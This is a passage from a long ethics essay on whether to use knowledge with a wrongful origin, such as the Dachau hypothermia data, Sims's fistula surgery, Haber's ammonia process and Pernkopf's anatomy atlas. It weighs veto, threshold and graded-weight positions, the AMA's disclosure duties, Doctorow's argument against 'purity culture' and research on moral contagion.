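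It is also unclear who should represent the dead. *Nazi Data and the Rights of Jews* (Post, 1988) says that the people whom Nazi doctors put in freezing water at Dachau were mostly Jews, but *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (Caplan, 2021) says they were mostly Poles and Russians. Other doctors at Dachau forced 90 Roma prisoners to live on sea water. If the right to decide belongs to victims, Jewish organisations can't exercise it for all of these people, and somebody would have to find out who was in each experiment before asking permission.

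Quinn also calls survivors the real moral experts in the debate. They know best how the use of the data affects them, and they can differ about this without any of them being mistaken, because the same publication might distress Vigorito and console someone else. But they also disagree about whether using the data is wrong, and they can't all be right about that. Other people also have something at stake, such as a fisherman who may fall into cold water, and a survivor has no special knowledge of what the fisherman is owed.

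A living survivor's objection to the use of her own records should usually be decisive. Her objection to the use of pooled data that includes them should also carry great weight, though a large benefit to someone else could outweigh it. Representatives of the dead have a weaker claim, because they have to guess what the dead would have wanted. Farahani and Janhonen would give these representatives seats on a board that approves each use, which seems about right.

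This matters more as the survivors die. Caplan, a bioethicist who helped organise a 1989 Minnesota conference on the data, recalls that survivors' opinions carried extra moral weight there and that people cited them less often in later years. Post quotes a survivor who expected none to be left by 2020 and asked who would then "be there to say 'No'."

### What using the data expresses

Some opponents would refuse the data even if every victim were dead and nobody could speak for them. Their concern is with what its use means:

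1. To use the results of an atrocity in everyday science is to treat the atrocity as everyday science.
2. A decent society should not treat an atrocity in this way, even if doing so harms nobody.
3. So it should leave the results unused.

Another objection is that using the results of wrongdoing endorses the methods, which is different from saying that users share the guilt or encourage new crimes. One anonymous survivor of the twin experiments told a researcher that agreeing to the data's use would give "a stamp of approval" to the methods. After the phosgene decision, Alan Nixon complained in *The Scientist* about using moral yardsticks to screen scientific information. Raymond Fink replied in *Reject Nazi Data* that a society which willfully uses such data tacitly endorses the way investigators got it, and he concluded that the prisoners' suffering *should* be in vain.

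Cohen asks readers to imagine a man who knowingly washes with soap made from the bodies of murdered prisoners. The man condemns the murders, his washing harms nobody, and the soap gets him clean. Most people would still think something was badly wrong with him.

*Like Building on Top of Auschwitz* (1993), a law journal article titled after a remark by Vigorito, makes the most developed case of this kind. It compares the data to the buildings at Dachau, which visitors remember partly because nobody uses them for anything else. Developers' plans to put a shopping centre beside the site of the Ravensbrück camp caused a public controversy, and the convenience of the shops would not have answered the objection. The article proposes that leaving the data unused could also be a memorial.

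People can read about an experiment without using its results. Jay Katz, a Yale law professor, wanted the experiments republished in full so that no one could deny them, but he wanted the data never to be used in science. Velvel Greene, who favoured keeping the data available, said that banning access smelled faintly of burning books, but Katz's proposal would let anyone read the record.

The ethicist Benjamin Freedman objected that someone who wants to make a statement should make one rather than merely fail to do something. The article answers that inaction can be eloquent, as when a prisoner goes on hunger strike or one country refuses to recognise another. This is true, but inaction is a weak protest if nobody hears about it. Thomas's refusal did express something, since Time reported it, but a scientist who quietly leaves a Dachau report out of the references expresses nothing to anyone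 else.

Quiet refusal can make matters worse. Robert Pozos, a physiologist who studied hypothermia and had once planned to publish the Dachau results, concluded in 1992 that researchers should not cite them but should still have access to them. Someone who followed the letter of this advice but not its spirit could use the results without citing them, hiding where they came from. Caplan worries most that tainted information silently becomes part of medical knowledge in this way.

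What people express by using the data also depends on how they use it. If a paper begins by describing what the experimenters did to their victims and condemning it, few readers will take the paper as approval. Cohen finds "more than a touch of moral hypocrisy" in condemning the experiments while using them, but ultimately accepts doing both when the data could save lives and there is no other source. That conclusion is reasonable, because the expressive argument is strong enough to rule out the soap and probably any cosmetic research, but preserving a memorial doesn't justify letting a child die.

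### Integrity and other people's lives

A person might accept all these replies and still not want to touch the data. The argument from integrity defends that choice:

1. Some commitments are so central to a person that acting against them is a kind of self-betrayal, even if it changes nothing else.
2. A refusal to build on torture can be a commitment of this kind.
3. People may keep such commitments, at least when they bear the cost themselves.
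4. So a person may decline to use the data, even if declining helps nobody.

*Nazi Data*, a case study in the Hastings Center Report, describes a hypothermia researcher, Dr. A, who believes the Dachau data is reliable and important for his work but is appalled at the thought of linking his own research to the crimes. Hartmut Hanauske-Abel, a doctor who lost his job in Germany after writing about his profession's complicity in Nazi crimes, told Sholiton that he would stop doing science if scientists and ethicists ever agreed to reuse the experiments.

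Pozos eventually kept the data out of his own work and recommended that other researchers decide for themselves. This fits the argument, because concern for one's own integrity can justify refusing to use something but not preventing others from using it. A patient with a strong enough objection may refuse a treatment that came from the camps, just as a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion.

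A doctor treating an unconscious child is in a different position, because the child would suffer for the sake of the doctor's conscience. PBS quotes a physician, the child of Holocaust survivors, who sympathised with the opponents but had seen children die of hypothermia and thought that saving one would justify using the data. A doctor who can't bring himself to use the data should tell the patient or the parents that the treatment exists and find a colleague who will give it. If there is no time for that, he should give it himself. Likewise, in Cohen's transplant case, the surgeon must let the dying patient decide whether to refuse the murdered man's heart.

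Some traditions allow a leader to refuse on other people's behalf. Cohen retells a story from the Talmud in which King Hezekiah hid a Book of Cures, partly because people recovered so easily that illness no longer made them humble before God. The sages approved, although the book could have saved lives. Cohen adds that only a completely righteous person could make such a decision, and thinks that people without someone of Hezekiah's authority have to use information that would save lives.

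Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor who wrote about unethical research, made a more modern argument for collective refusal. He thought losing data from such research would matter less than the "far reaching moral loss to medicine" from publishing it. A profession can have its own standards, and patients have good reason to want it to keep them. But they also want to get better, so a profession that refuses useful knowledge to protect its integrity has to show that its patients don't lose more than they gain.

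Lee Thomas's position was closer to the doctor's than to the patient's. The 22 scientists could have declined to work on the phosgene study on grounds of conscience, but Thomas was deciding for people who lived near the factories and would breathe whatever the rules allowed. He could justify leaving the data out if the animal experiments and workers' records were good enough to protect those residents. If they weren't, his staff's feeling that using the data debased them was not a sufficient reason to exclude it.

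## The case for using it, and the trouble with demanding a clean origin

Lee Thomas refused the phosgene data partly because he believed he had other evidence, but John Hayward, a biologist at the University of Victoria in Canada, believed he had none. Hayward tested cold-water survival suits and wanted to know how long a suit would protect someone close to death. He could not ethically chill volunteers that far. Sigmund Rascher, a doctor at Dachau, had done it to about 300 prisoners, and 80 to 90 of them died. Cohen recounts that Hayward used Rascher's record of the prisoners' cooling rates to estimate how the suits would perform at near-fatal temperatures. Rescue teams can use such estimates to judge whether someone from a capsized boat may still be alive.

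Hayward did not like using the data, but he said that "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world," and that leaving it unused would be equally bad. The Science Creative Quarterly's *On Whose Shoulders We Stand* reports that he also used the cooling curves to design a survival coat that has reportedly saved lives.

### The salvage argument

Hayward was relying on the salvage argument, that since nobody can undo a past wrong, people should draw whatever good they can from it. In a letter to The Scientist supporting Alan Nixon's essay (*Letters*), Farnsworth argued that scientists could make amends for the Nazi experiments by getting useful information out of them. "Amends" seems the wrong word, since the benefits go to boaters and not to the prisoners or their families. But the salvage argument doesn't depend on making amends, only on the claim that the boater's life matters.

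Farahani and Janhonen give a utilitarian argument for using the data, which they consider the most substantial one. Utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, so they can condemn the experiments as firmly as anyone. But they see no real difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it, so discarding a finding that could save someone would add to the harm the experiments caused.

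Suppose the victims suffered an amount of harm *V*, and using the data would now do an amount of good *B*. The total is *B* − *V* if people use the data and −*V* if they refuse. The victims' suffering appears in both totals, so it makes no difference to the choice. Any new harm from using the data, such as distress to survivors or encouragement to other experimenters, does make a difference. If this harm is *H*, a utilitarian should use the data whenever *B* is greater than *H*.

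Someone who thinks the living owe something to the dead won't accept that *V* drops out of the calculation. Still, the calculation is a useful check on the common mistake of reasoning as though refusing the data would make what happened less horrific.

People also use the argument outside medicine. BMJ's *Of Tusks and Tuskegee* (2012), a post on the Journal of Medical Ethics blog, discusses a Manchester laboratory that obtained a piece of confiscated elephant tusk from British customs officers. The scientists wanted to use it in place of human bone to test drugs that might slow osteoporosis. The ivory could not be sold, for the same reasons that importing it is illegal. One of the scientists argued that, since the elephant was already dead, medical research was a better use for its tusk than "a bauble that sits on a shelf gathering dust."

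According to the post, this argument has power but is probably not decisive. If scientists have no duty to do research, then nobody is wronged when a particular study doesn't happen, and a wish to avoid involvement in wrongdoing may be reason enough not to use the ivory.

This is fairly convincing for the tusk, because no particular patient was waiting for the result and the laboratory might have found another material. It is much less convincing for a doctor who has a patient in front of him and knows a treatment that works. Most people think a passer-by who can easily pull a child out of a pond must do so, even though he didn't push the child in. Hayward's case falls somewhere in between, because he couldn't name the people his suits would save but could be fairly sure that some fishing boats would sink.

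### Whether facts can be guilty

People who favour use often add that facts are morally neutral. A prisoner's temperature after an hour in ice water would be the same if a shipwreck had put him there. Farahani and Janhonen reply that objectors condemn only the use of these facts. Cohen thinks even the word "data" makes the choice too easy, because it sounds unconnected to the people who were tortured.

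Facts can't be blamed for how people obtained them. That is a good reason not to destroy the records or pretend that they are false, but it settles little else.

In *Using Nazi Scientific Data*, which takes the Victoria research as its example, Martin (1986) suggests comparing the proposal to discard possibly valuable data with religious sacrifice, as the philosopher George Santayana described it. Martin relates such sacrifice to the practice of burying the dead in expensive coffins, a ceremony many people find more meaningful because it is costly. Martin also thinks that an act expressing a moral attitude can have a private meaning. If so, a scientist who leaves out a Dachau report may be doing something meaningful even if nobody else knows about it.

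But a family that buys an expensive coffin pays for it. If Hayward had discarded the cooling curves as a mark of respect, the harm would have fallen on people in the water, who had not agreed to this. The comparison supports refusal only when the people refusing bear most of the harm.

Godlovitch (1997), in *Forbidding Nasty Knowledge*, accepts that there is a strong utilitarian case for using information obtained through wrongdoing, and that any practical, humane person would use it where it could help. He still thinks a moral unease remains, which is neither sentimentality nor squeamishness, because the user gains from an evil and may seem to show some respect for the people who committed it. He examines several arguments meant to remove the unease and finds them all inadequate.

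This seems right, and it is compatible with what Hayward did. Someone can be justified in doing something and still have good reason to feel bad about it, like a doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Hayward said he used the data "with my guard up." A researcher who felt nothing would be more likely to leave the victims out of the paper, or to use the data when something else would do.

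### What refusing Sims's operation would cost

Fistula surgery is a better test of the salvage argument than the Dachau data, because nobody doubts that the surgery works and a great many people need it.

Between 1845 and 1849, J. Marion Sims operated repeatedly on enslaved women in a small hospital behind his house in Montgomery, Alabama. There were up to sixteen of them, according to *Honoring the enslaved African American foremothers of modern women's health*, but he named only three in his autobiography: Anarcha, Lucy and Betsey. He operated on Anarcha 30 times. Anaesthetic was not yet available when he began, and he still used none after surgeons demonstrated ether in 1846. In June 1849 he tried stitches of silver wire instead of silk, and Anarcha's wounds finally healed.

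Writers disagree about how badly Sims behaved. *Honoring the enslaved African American foremothers* describes years of medical abuse without consent. *The Legacy of James Marion Sims* (Shende, Jagtap and Goswami, 2024) points out that the women had a terrible condition with no other treatment, and that the surviving records describe them as willing. But it also notes that nobody recorded the women's own views, and that the law required consent only from their owners, who would profit if they recovered. A surgeon's word that an enslaved woman agreed is weak evidence, since she could hardly have refused safely. The operation's origin therefore includes a serious wrong even on a fairly generous view of Sims.

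The United Nations' *Her Health, Her Right* estimates that nearly half a million women and girls still live with obstetric fistula, with thousands of new cases every year. They leak urine, faeces or both, and many become isolated, depressed and poorer. In about 90 percent of cases, the baby died. The UN's population fund supported nearly 150,000 repairs between 2003 and 2024. The Fistula Foundation, a charity, paid for 19,577 operations in 2025, up from 527 in 2009.

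If surgeons stopped operating until they had a method with a clean history, and this took five years, the charity's patients alone would miss about 98,000 operations at the 2025 rate. In this case, demanding a clean origin would also lead to more unethical research. To develop the new method, surgeons would have to try unproven ones on women with fistulas while withholding one they knew worked, which no ethics committee should allow.

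Refusing to use Sims's technique would do nothing for Anarcha, Lucy or Betsey. It is hard to know what dead people would have wanted, but the guess is safer for Sims's patients than for the prisoners at Dachau, because his patients had the injury the technique treats. They probably would not have wanted other women to go on living with it.

People angry about Sims have found ways to act on their anger that don't affect patients. *Core issues, case studies, and the need for expanded Legacy African American genomics* records that New York City removed his statue from Central Park in 2018. The Hastings Center's *This Doctor Experimented on Slaves*, an essay in favour of removing or redoing the statue, notes that the pedestal praised his services to mankind without mentioning the women.

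### The purity standard

The purity standard, which demands an origin free of serious wrong, would rule out the fistula operation, and that is already a strong objection to it. Critics usually argue more broadly that the standard would rule out nearly every technology, a conclusion nobody could accept (a reductio ad absurdum).

The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow made this argument on his blog, Pluralistic, on 19 February 2026, after mentioning that he checks his posts for typing errors with an AI model that runs on his laptop. He expected some readers to object to the model's origins, and he called their attitude "purity culture." He argued that anyone who wants to avoid technology that came from immoral circumstances or an immoral mind will have to give up the computer as well. Its chips descend from the work of William Shockley, whom he calls an "odious, paranoid racist."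 The network that delivers his blog depends on packet switching, which breaks a message into small blocks that travel separately. He credits packet switching partly to "literal war-criminals" at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advised the military.

Some of Doctorow's history is imprecise. He says that Shockley won a Nobel Prize for co-inventing the silicon transistor, but the first transistors were made of germanium, and Shockley shared the prize with John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, who built the first one. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, worked out the idea of packet switching, and Doctorow doesn't accuse him of anything specific. Donald Davies arrived at the same idea independently in Britain. These corrections barely weaken the argument, because a strict purity standard would count a single bad contributor against the whole technology.

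Fritz Haber is a stronger example than any of Doctorow's. In 1909 Haber, a German chemist, showed how to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air. Carl Bosch then turned the method into an industrial process, which factories use to make nitrogen fertiliser. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in Nature Geoscience in 2008 that this fertiliser was feeding 48 percent of the world's population. Haber also led Germany's work on chemical weapons in the First World War, and in April 1915 he personally supervised the release of chlorine gas at Ypres in Belgium. If his conduct ruled out using the process, about half of humanity would lose the food it depends on.

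Requiring every discovery behind a technology to be free of wrongdoing would rule out almost anything complicated, even if wrongdoing were rare. A modern device depends on a great many earlier discoveries. If 1 percent of discoveries involved a serious wrong, and these were scattered at random, the chance that a device depending on *n* discoveries had an entirely clean origin would be 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 37 percent for 100 discoveries and about 5 percent for 300.

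### How much the reductio proves

Doctorow's examples involve different kinds of wrongdoing, and some involve none. He mentions that the Nazis rejected Einstein's physics as "Jewish science," which was foolish as well as antisemitic because Einstein was right. But Einstein had done nothing wrong, so we can't learn from his case how to treat a discovery by someone who had. Shockley's racism played no part in how he and his colleagues made the transistor. Haber's gas attacks came after his work on ammonia and contributed nothing to it.

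A defender of the purity standard could therefore retreat to a narrower rule and object only to wrongs committed in order to make the technology. This rule would allow the transistor and the fertiliser. Of the items on Doctorow's list, it would still exclude the satellite launchers descended from Wernher von Braun's rocket, which slave labourers built.

The narrower rule would still severely restrict medicine. Velvel Greene, who wanted to keep the Nazi records available, worried about where suppressing them would lead, and Farahani and Janhonen add that much early medical knowledge would be lost if doctors rejected everything obtained by violating someone's self-determination. In 2016 Colb noted that American regulators required animal tests before a medicine went into human trials. Congress removed that requirement in 2022, but anyone who considers such tests a serious wrong would still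 have to refuse the many medicines already tested under it. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* records that scientists developed vaccines against rubella, chickenpox, hepatitis A and shingles with cells descended from aborted fetuses, so people who consider abortion a serious wrong would have to refuse those vaccines too.

The defender could retreat again and refuse only technologies that came from torture or murder. The reductio doesn't work against this position, because there are so few of these technologies that someone could avoid them all and still live an almost ordinary life. An argument against it has to address the case of the fisherman in cold water instead of listing silicon chips and satellites.

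### A veto, a threshold and a graded weight

The reductio is also weaker against people who count a bad origin as a reason against using a technology, but not a decisive one. They might do this in at least two ways.

Someone who applies a threshold refuses a tainted technology unless its benefit passes a fixed bar. The American Medical Association's rule on data from cruel experiments is roughly like this, because it makes an exception only when lives depend on the knowledge. Someone who gives origin a graded weight requires more benefit the worse the wrong was and the more closely it is connected with the technology.

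Let *B* be the benefit of a use over the best clean alternative. A person with a threshold accepts the use if *B* is greater than a fixed number *T*. A person with a graded weight accepts it if *B* is greater than *W*, where *W* depends on the wrong. A veto is a threshold with *T* set at infinity.

The table applies these rules to one use of each of four technologies. It sets the threshold at saving lives, feeding people or curing a serious condition.

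| Technology and use | Veto | Threshold | Graded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fistula surgery, for a woman with no other cure | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Haber's ammonia, to fertilise food crops | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Transistors, in a games console | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Dachau cooling curves, to design a survival suit | Refuse | Accept if lives depend on them | Accept only if they add a lot to other evidence |

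The veto rules out all of these technologies, which is plainly unacceptable for the first two. The reductio shows that *T* can't be infinite, but it doesn't show that *T* or *W* is zero. A person can agree with everything Doctorow says about chips and networks and still hold that a bad origin should sometimes change the decision.

The games console causes some trouble for the threshold. If every use of a tainted technology had to save lives or cure a disease, people would have to give up most of their entertainment because of Shockley's opinions. A person who uses a threshold can respond by lowering it for minor faults or applying it only to the gravest wrongs, but someone who insists on a veto for every serious wrong can't make either change without giving up that position.

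Graded weight seems the most sensible of these rules, mainly because it can treat Shockley and Rascher differently. It can also be stricter than a threshold. Suppose that, on some scale, the cooling curves have a benefit of 60, the threshold is 50, and murdering prisoners has a weight of 80. The threshold would then allow the use, but graded weight would forbid it. However, nobody has a reliable way to fix such numbers. Farahani and Janhonen imagine that the Nazi records contained a great advance in treating cancer, and suspect that many people's intuitions would change at some point as the benefit grew. They ask whether the defenders of dignity or the utilitarians should then have to prove their case, and there's no obvious answer.

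A rough ranking may be enough for most decisions, though. Colb, a vegan, applies something like this in her own life. She accepts that needing a medicine is entirely different from wanting butter, and thinks it would be harsh to judge a sick person who accepted a kidney of suspicious origin. *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine* gives a vaccine's origin very little weight. It supports pursuing vaccines that religious objectors can accept, other things being equal, but not if people would die as a result.

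### Old wrongs

Another possible escape from the reductio is to say that very old wrongs no longer count. Godlovitch points out that people benefit all the time from great evils of the distant past without unease. Visitors to Liverpool, for example, walk down streets that slave traders' money helped to build. It looks inconsistent to be comfortable there but horrified by a graph from Dachau.

Godlovitch explains the inconsistency with what he calls a principle of decent delay, under which people may ignore where their benefits came from after enough time has passed. He traces this to ordinary forgetfulness, which lets people live reasonably decent lives while staying sensitive to newer wrongs that affect their relations with others. He offers the principle as an explanation of how people behave and is more cautious about whether it justifies that behavior.

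He is right to be cautious, because the number of years can't matter in itself. If time makes a difference, it is probably because the victims and the people who loved them die, the wrongdoers can no longer profit, and fewer people are likely to see using the results as approval. Where these things have not happened, a long delay doesn't help much.

Unease doesn't always fade, either. Sims's patients suffered about a century before Rascher's, but most doctors admired Sims until well into the twentieth century. Serious criticism became common only after that, as people began to notice his patients' suffering. If forgetting were enough to make a benefit acceptable, historians who recovered the names of Anarcha, Betsey and Lucy would have made the operation less acceptable, which is absurd.

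### Taking the technology over

Doctorow wants people to seize a technology and make it their own instead of simply accepting it along with its owners. If a convicted monopolist controls the protocol that computers on a network use to communicate, he suggests, programmers should copy it, release a free version and leave the monopolist behind. He seems to have in mind Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with computers running Microsoft's Windows. He thinks people get good technology by freeing it from its "monstrous forebears" rather than by insisting on sinless ingredients.

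Something similar happened to Shockley in 1957, when eight of his employees, tired of his management, left and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild became far more successful than he did at making silicon devices, and its customers benefited from the transistor without paying Shockley's company.

This is a good answer when the complaint is about who controls a technology or profits from it. Unlike a boycott, it also leaves the people who do it with something they can use. But it can do little about a harm that is already complete. Nobody owns fistula surgery, and any surgeon may perform or improve it, but this has given nothing to the descendants of the women in Montgomery. Likewise, making Rascher's tables free would not change how he got the data.

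Taking over a technology can also create new grievances. In *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow*, published on brennan.day, Brennan Brown complains that Ollama, the free program Doctorow uses to run his typo-checker, relies heavily on another free project, llama.cpp, but for over a year left out copyright notices that llama.cpp's licence required. If Brown is right, Doctorow's example of a liberated technology has a dispute over credit in its origin. As with streptomycin, this is a reason to fix the notices but hardly a reason to stop using the program.

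### Whether anyone holds the veto

Doctorow's critics deny that they hold the view he attacks. The German technology critic who writes as tante replied the next day in *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*. Hähnel (2026), in *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)*, quotes tante's complaint that Doctorow is arguing with a made-up figure. Neither side believes anyone can live with perfect purity.

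Brown writes that people oppose generative AI because of harms they believe it is doing now, not "because of problematic creators." tante similarly writes in *Acting ethically in an imperfect world* that refusers object to products with "clearly defined harms." According to tante, they know their refusal won't make the companies disappear, but they want their actions to fit their values. tante also rejects the idea of liberating technology because "Technology doesn't need liberation, people do."

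This reply succeeds against the reductio. Someone who avoids a product because its factory is poisoning a river today has no reason to worry about Shockley, since using the transistor he helped invent 80 years ago doesn't poison a river. Whether the critics are right about AI still depends on what the companies are doing and whether users support it.

Plenty of people, though, say they won't use anything made by a particular person, and Doctorow's list is a fair challenge to them. They can try to show that their case is different, or accept that they have been inconsistent.

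Inconsistency doesn't prove that objectors should give up their objection. Brown, who avoids animal products, thinks that almost any argument against generative AI applies even more strongly to eating meat, and that many people who refuse to use AI still eat meat. But Brown does not conclude that they should start using AI. They could equally become consistent by giving up meat. The reductio against demanding a clean origin succeeds because the demand would also rule out fertiliser, which nobody can seriously propose to give up. It would be much weaker if the demand ruled out only luxuries.

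Some people reject particular uses without applying the purity standard. Raymond Fink's letter to The Scientist rejected the Nazi data outright, and Gisela Konopka wanted it forgotten. *Religious Concerns About COVID-19 Vaccines* describes a comparable view about vaccines, that anyone who thinks using fetal cell lines makes abortion legitimate must reject all use of them. People who hold these views believe that a particular use endorses or joins in a particular wrong, so a list of other tainted technologies does not show that they are mistaken.

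### Moral contagion

Doctorow suspects that the objectors are strongly influenced by a culture, but some of their reluctance may come from a much more common aversion to things connected with wrongdoing. In the podcast episode *Thought Lab 2*, Sagar (2021) asks whether it is all right to eat with the knife that someone used to murder your family. Most people would choose another knife, even if that one had been cleaned and was safe to use.

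Psychologists call this contagion. People react as if contact with something bad leaves a trace, even when they know that nothing physical remains. In the 1990s, Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin asked American adults to imagine wearing clothes, such as a sweater, that had belonged to various people, including someone with an infectious disease and someone evil. They also asked whether treatments such as washing would help. Washing tended to help when the previous owner was ill but was much less effective when the owner was evil, so the participants seemed to think of evil as more like a spirit than a germ.

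Arber Tasimi and Susan Gelman looked for the same reaction to money in the eight experiments of *Dirty Money* (2017). Money should be a hard case for contagion because one banknote buys as much as another, but people said they were less likely to want money if it was stolen. Several experiments tested whether people were only worried about the consequences of accepting it, and the results counted against this explanation. People were willing to give stolen money to charity, as though a good act could make up for its history. In the last experiment, Tasimi and Gelman asked about real events in the participants' lives and again found some reluctance to take tainted money.

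George Newman and Daylian Cain studied a related effect in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), which reports four experiments. In one, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Those who read about the shelter judged the man less moral, although his motive was the same and his work helped homeless people. The effect weakened when Newman and Cain reminded people that someone acting from self-interest could have chosen to do no good at all.

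None of these experiments tested whether people would refuse a medical treatment. Turning down an imaginary sweater has no consequences, and someone with a fistula might feel the same sense of contagion and have the operation anyway. Newman and Cain's work is the least direct evidence, because it is about mixed motives rather than past wrongs, but it suggests that people may judge a tainted benefit against a perfect version of it when they should be comparing it with no benefit at all. For fistula surgery, that means considering what happens to the patient without the operation.

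Explaining people's reluctance as a feeling of contagion, with philosophical arguments added later, doesn't show that they are wrong to feel it, just as Sims's cruelty doesn't show that his operation fails. Dismissing every objection because of its psychological source would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which the objectors themselves are often accused of committing.

The experiments weaken the feeling that using something is wrong as evidence that it is wrong. If people feel much the same about a freshly washed sweater, the feeling alone shows very little. A person who can point to a survivor's objection, or to money that still goes to the wrongdoer, doesn't depend on that feeling.

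The feeling may also be worth having. Sagar thinks that inconsistent, irrational emotions drive human morality and that this is good. Farahani and Janhonen suggest that if society can't do without the idea of human dignity, a habit of associating the Nazi data with evil could be very useful. This is plausible for a scientist deciding whether to collaborate with a brutal regime, since disgust may stop him before he talks himself into it. It is less plausible for a woman deciding whether to have an operation, because refusing wouldn't stop any experiment and she could lose a lot by it.

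One way to tell contagion from principle is to ask what would remove the reluctance. If a journal deleted every mention of where the Dachau data came from, someone who objects on principle would be more upset, while someone reacting to contagion might feel better. Campaigners have petitioned to take Sims's name off several surgical instruments, including a retractor and a pair of scissors. A patient who would hate a surgeon to use a Sims retractor may not mind the same instrument under another name, and medical students can still learn who Sims was and what he did to Anarcha.

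## The case for using it under conditions

People who would use tainted results under conditions think a bad origin limits when a result may be used and what its users must say, but doesn't forbid using it. They would keep Sims's retractor in the operating theatre, and they usually want it to be easy to find out who Sims was, even though taking his name off it may spare a patient some unease.

Kristine Moe, a journalist, set out an early version of this argument in the Hastings Center Report in 1984. She had asked medical journalists, Holocaust scholars and ethicists whether scientists should cite the Nazi data. Some thought journals needed no policy, some wanted to exclude the data entirely, and others would have printed parts of it or added a disclaimer. Moe concluded that scientists should use the data only if it was clearly valid and no other source existed, and that they should acknowledge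 the horror that produced it. *Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?* (2012), a blog post named after her article, quotes her view that "some good may be salvaged from the ashes."

Arthur Caplan reached a similar position without knowing of Moe's article, but he also specified what the benefit had to be. When Robert Pozos asked him about the Dachau data in 1988, Caplan argued that using such information was justifiable if there was no other way to save a life or prevent disability or intense suffering. He does not accept war or national security as a reason, which excludes some of the data's main users. He had discovered that armed forces in many countries, including the United States, drew on the Dachau results after the war.

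Caplan also wants users to condemn how the information was obtained, to teach its history and to choose their words carefully. Calling the work at Dachau "research" gives it some of the authority of medicine. He thinks the word fits there, because expert scientists were trying to produce valid data, but not in other camps where "inept sadists" maimed people. The reliability of even the Dachau data is disputed.

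### The AMA's exception and its four duties

When the AMA's delegates requested a ban on material that violated the Nuremberg Code, the association's ethics council advised against it. The council explained why in a 1998 background report, which the AMA publishes with its current rule, Opinion 7.2.2.

The council's main reason against a ban was that codes of research ethics differ. The Nuremberg Code gives priority to the subject's consent, while the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki relied more on the doctor's responsibility for the subject's welfare. A ban would also have reached further than the delegates probably intended. Andreas Vesalius based his 1543 anatomy book on the bodies of executed criminals, and many later researchers experimented on themselves. The council considered both practices unacceptable today, but thought boycotting all such work might be unrealistic and bad for patients.

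It therefore recommended that editors review doubtful research carefully, but that doctors not use the results of atrocities unless lives depend on them and there is no adequate alternative.

The council was persuaded neither by the idea that good use redeems the victims' suffering nor by the reply that use prolongs the evil. Both assume that later events can change the moral significance of earlier ones. Yet the same report, oddly, lists giving an experiment "some redemptive value" among the things that make its use appropriate.

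When authors, reviewers and editors rely on the rare exception in Opinion 7.2.2, they have four duties:

- to disclose that the study falls short of current ethical standards;
- to describe what was unethical about it and acknowledge that it was wrong;
- to give a compelling ethical reason for using it, such as saving lives when no other data exist;
- to pay respect to the victims.

The 1998 version also asked them to avoid trivialising the victims' trauma and to endorse higher standards. The council said clearly that no disclaimer could put right what the experimenters did.

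Giving a reason is the most demanding of these duties, because authors must explain in print why no alternative would do, and a reader who knows of one can contradict them. Kirkwood thinks the rules are still too weak. He wants researchers to check that the perpetrators' families gain nothing and to ask whether the work could benefit the victims' descendants or communities, which comes close to making compensation a condition.

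The exception is extremely narrow because it requires that lives would "certainly be lost" without the data. Hayward could not have shown that about his survival suits. A treatment that ended years of agony without prolonging anyone's life would not meet this requirement either, although it would meet Caplan's standard.

### Pernkopf's atlas

The AMA's council cited Eduard Pernkopf's anatomy atlas as an example of tainted material that doctors could easily replace. The council said the atlas contained photographs taken during Nazi experiments and that modern photographs and computer models were better teaching tools. The pictures are in fact paintings of dissected corpses, and some surgeons think nothing else is as good.

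Pernkopf was an active Nazi who became dean of the Vienna medical school and took part in removing Jewish colleagues and political opponents. Most of those dismissed emigrated, but some killed themselves and others died in concentration camps. His illustrators were Nazis or sympathisers. Erich Lepier added a swastika to his signature, Karl Endtresser wrote the "ss" in his name as the lightning bolts of the SS, and Franz Batke wrote the "44" in "1944" the same way. Someone later airbrushed out Lepier's swastikas, but the lightning bolts remained.

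The atlas appeared in five languages, and surgeons admired it for decades. *Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* (Yee, Zubovic and colleagues, 2018) traces how the atlas's history became known. In the 1980s the physician Gerald Weissmann revealed Pernkopf's Nazi Party membership, and David Williams, a medical illustrator, interviewed Batke, the last surviving artist. The publisher stopped printing the atlas in 1994. Howard Israel, an oral surgeon in New York, and William Seidelman, a Canadian doctor, kept asking whose bodies the paintings showed. In 1997 Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance authority, formally asked the Austrians to find out.

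The University of Vienna's investigators found that between 1938 and 1945 the anatomy institute received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people. Some had been guillotined after trials in Vienna, and the Gestapo had shot the others at a rifle range. More than half of the executions were political, including 526 for "high treason," which could mean active resistance or a minor crime. Eight of the dead were Jewish, and the family of one recovered the body. The investigators found no evidence that the institute took bodies from the two nearby concentration camps.

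Of the atlas's 791 illustrations, 41 definitely show people from this group. About 350 more date from the Nazi years, and nobody knows whose bodies they show. So the share showing victims is between 5 percent and about half, and could be higher because the institute kept some of the bodies for several years after the war and the artists went on painting.

Anatomists had long used the bodies of executed prisoners legally. Under the Nazis, the number of people the state executed changed, as did the reasons for executing them. Pernkopf took advantage of murders that courts and police were already committing, and nothing in the findings suggests that the regime killed anyone so that an artist could paint the body. That makes the atlas's origin less bad than that of Rascher's cooling curves.

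### An operation on a knee

Yee and colleagues describe a 50-year-old woman who had severe nerve pain in her right knee after a partial knee replacement. Further operations made the pain worse. She rated it 9 out of 10 and said she would consider having the leg amputated if nothing else worked.

Her surgeon, Susan Mackinnon of Washington University in St. Louis, planned to free the saphenous nerve, which runs down the inner thigh, and cut out the damaged nerve tissue. Mackinnon had 30 years' experience, but this operation is rare and she had done few like it. The nerve lies beneath a sheet of tissue, among smaller nerves that a surgeon can easily mistake for it. Mackinnon couldn't find the nerve and paused the operation.

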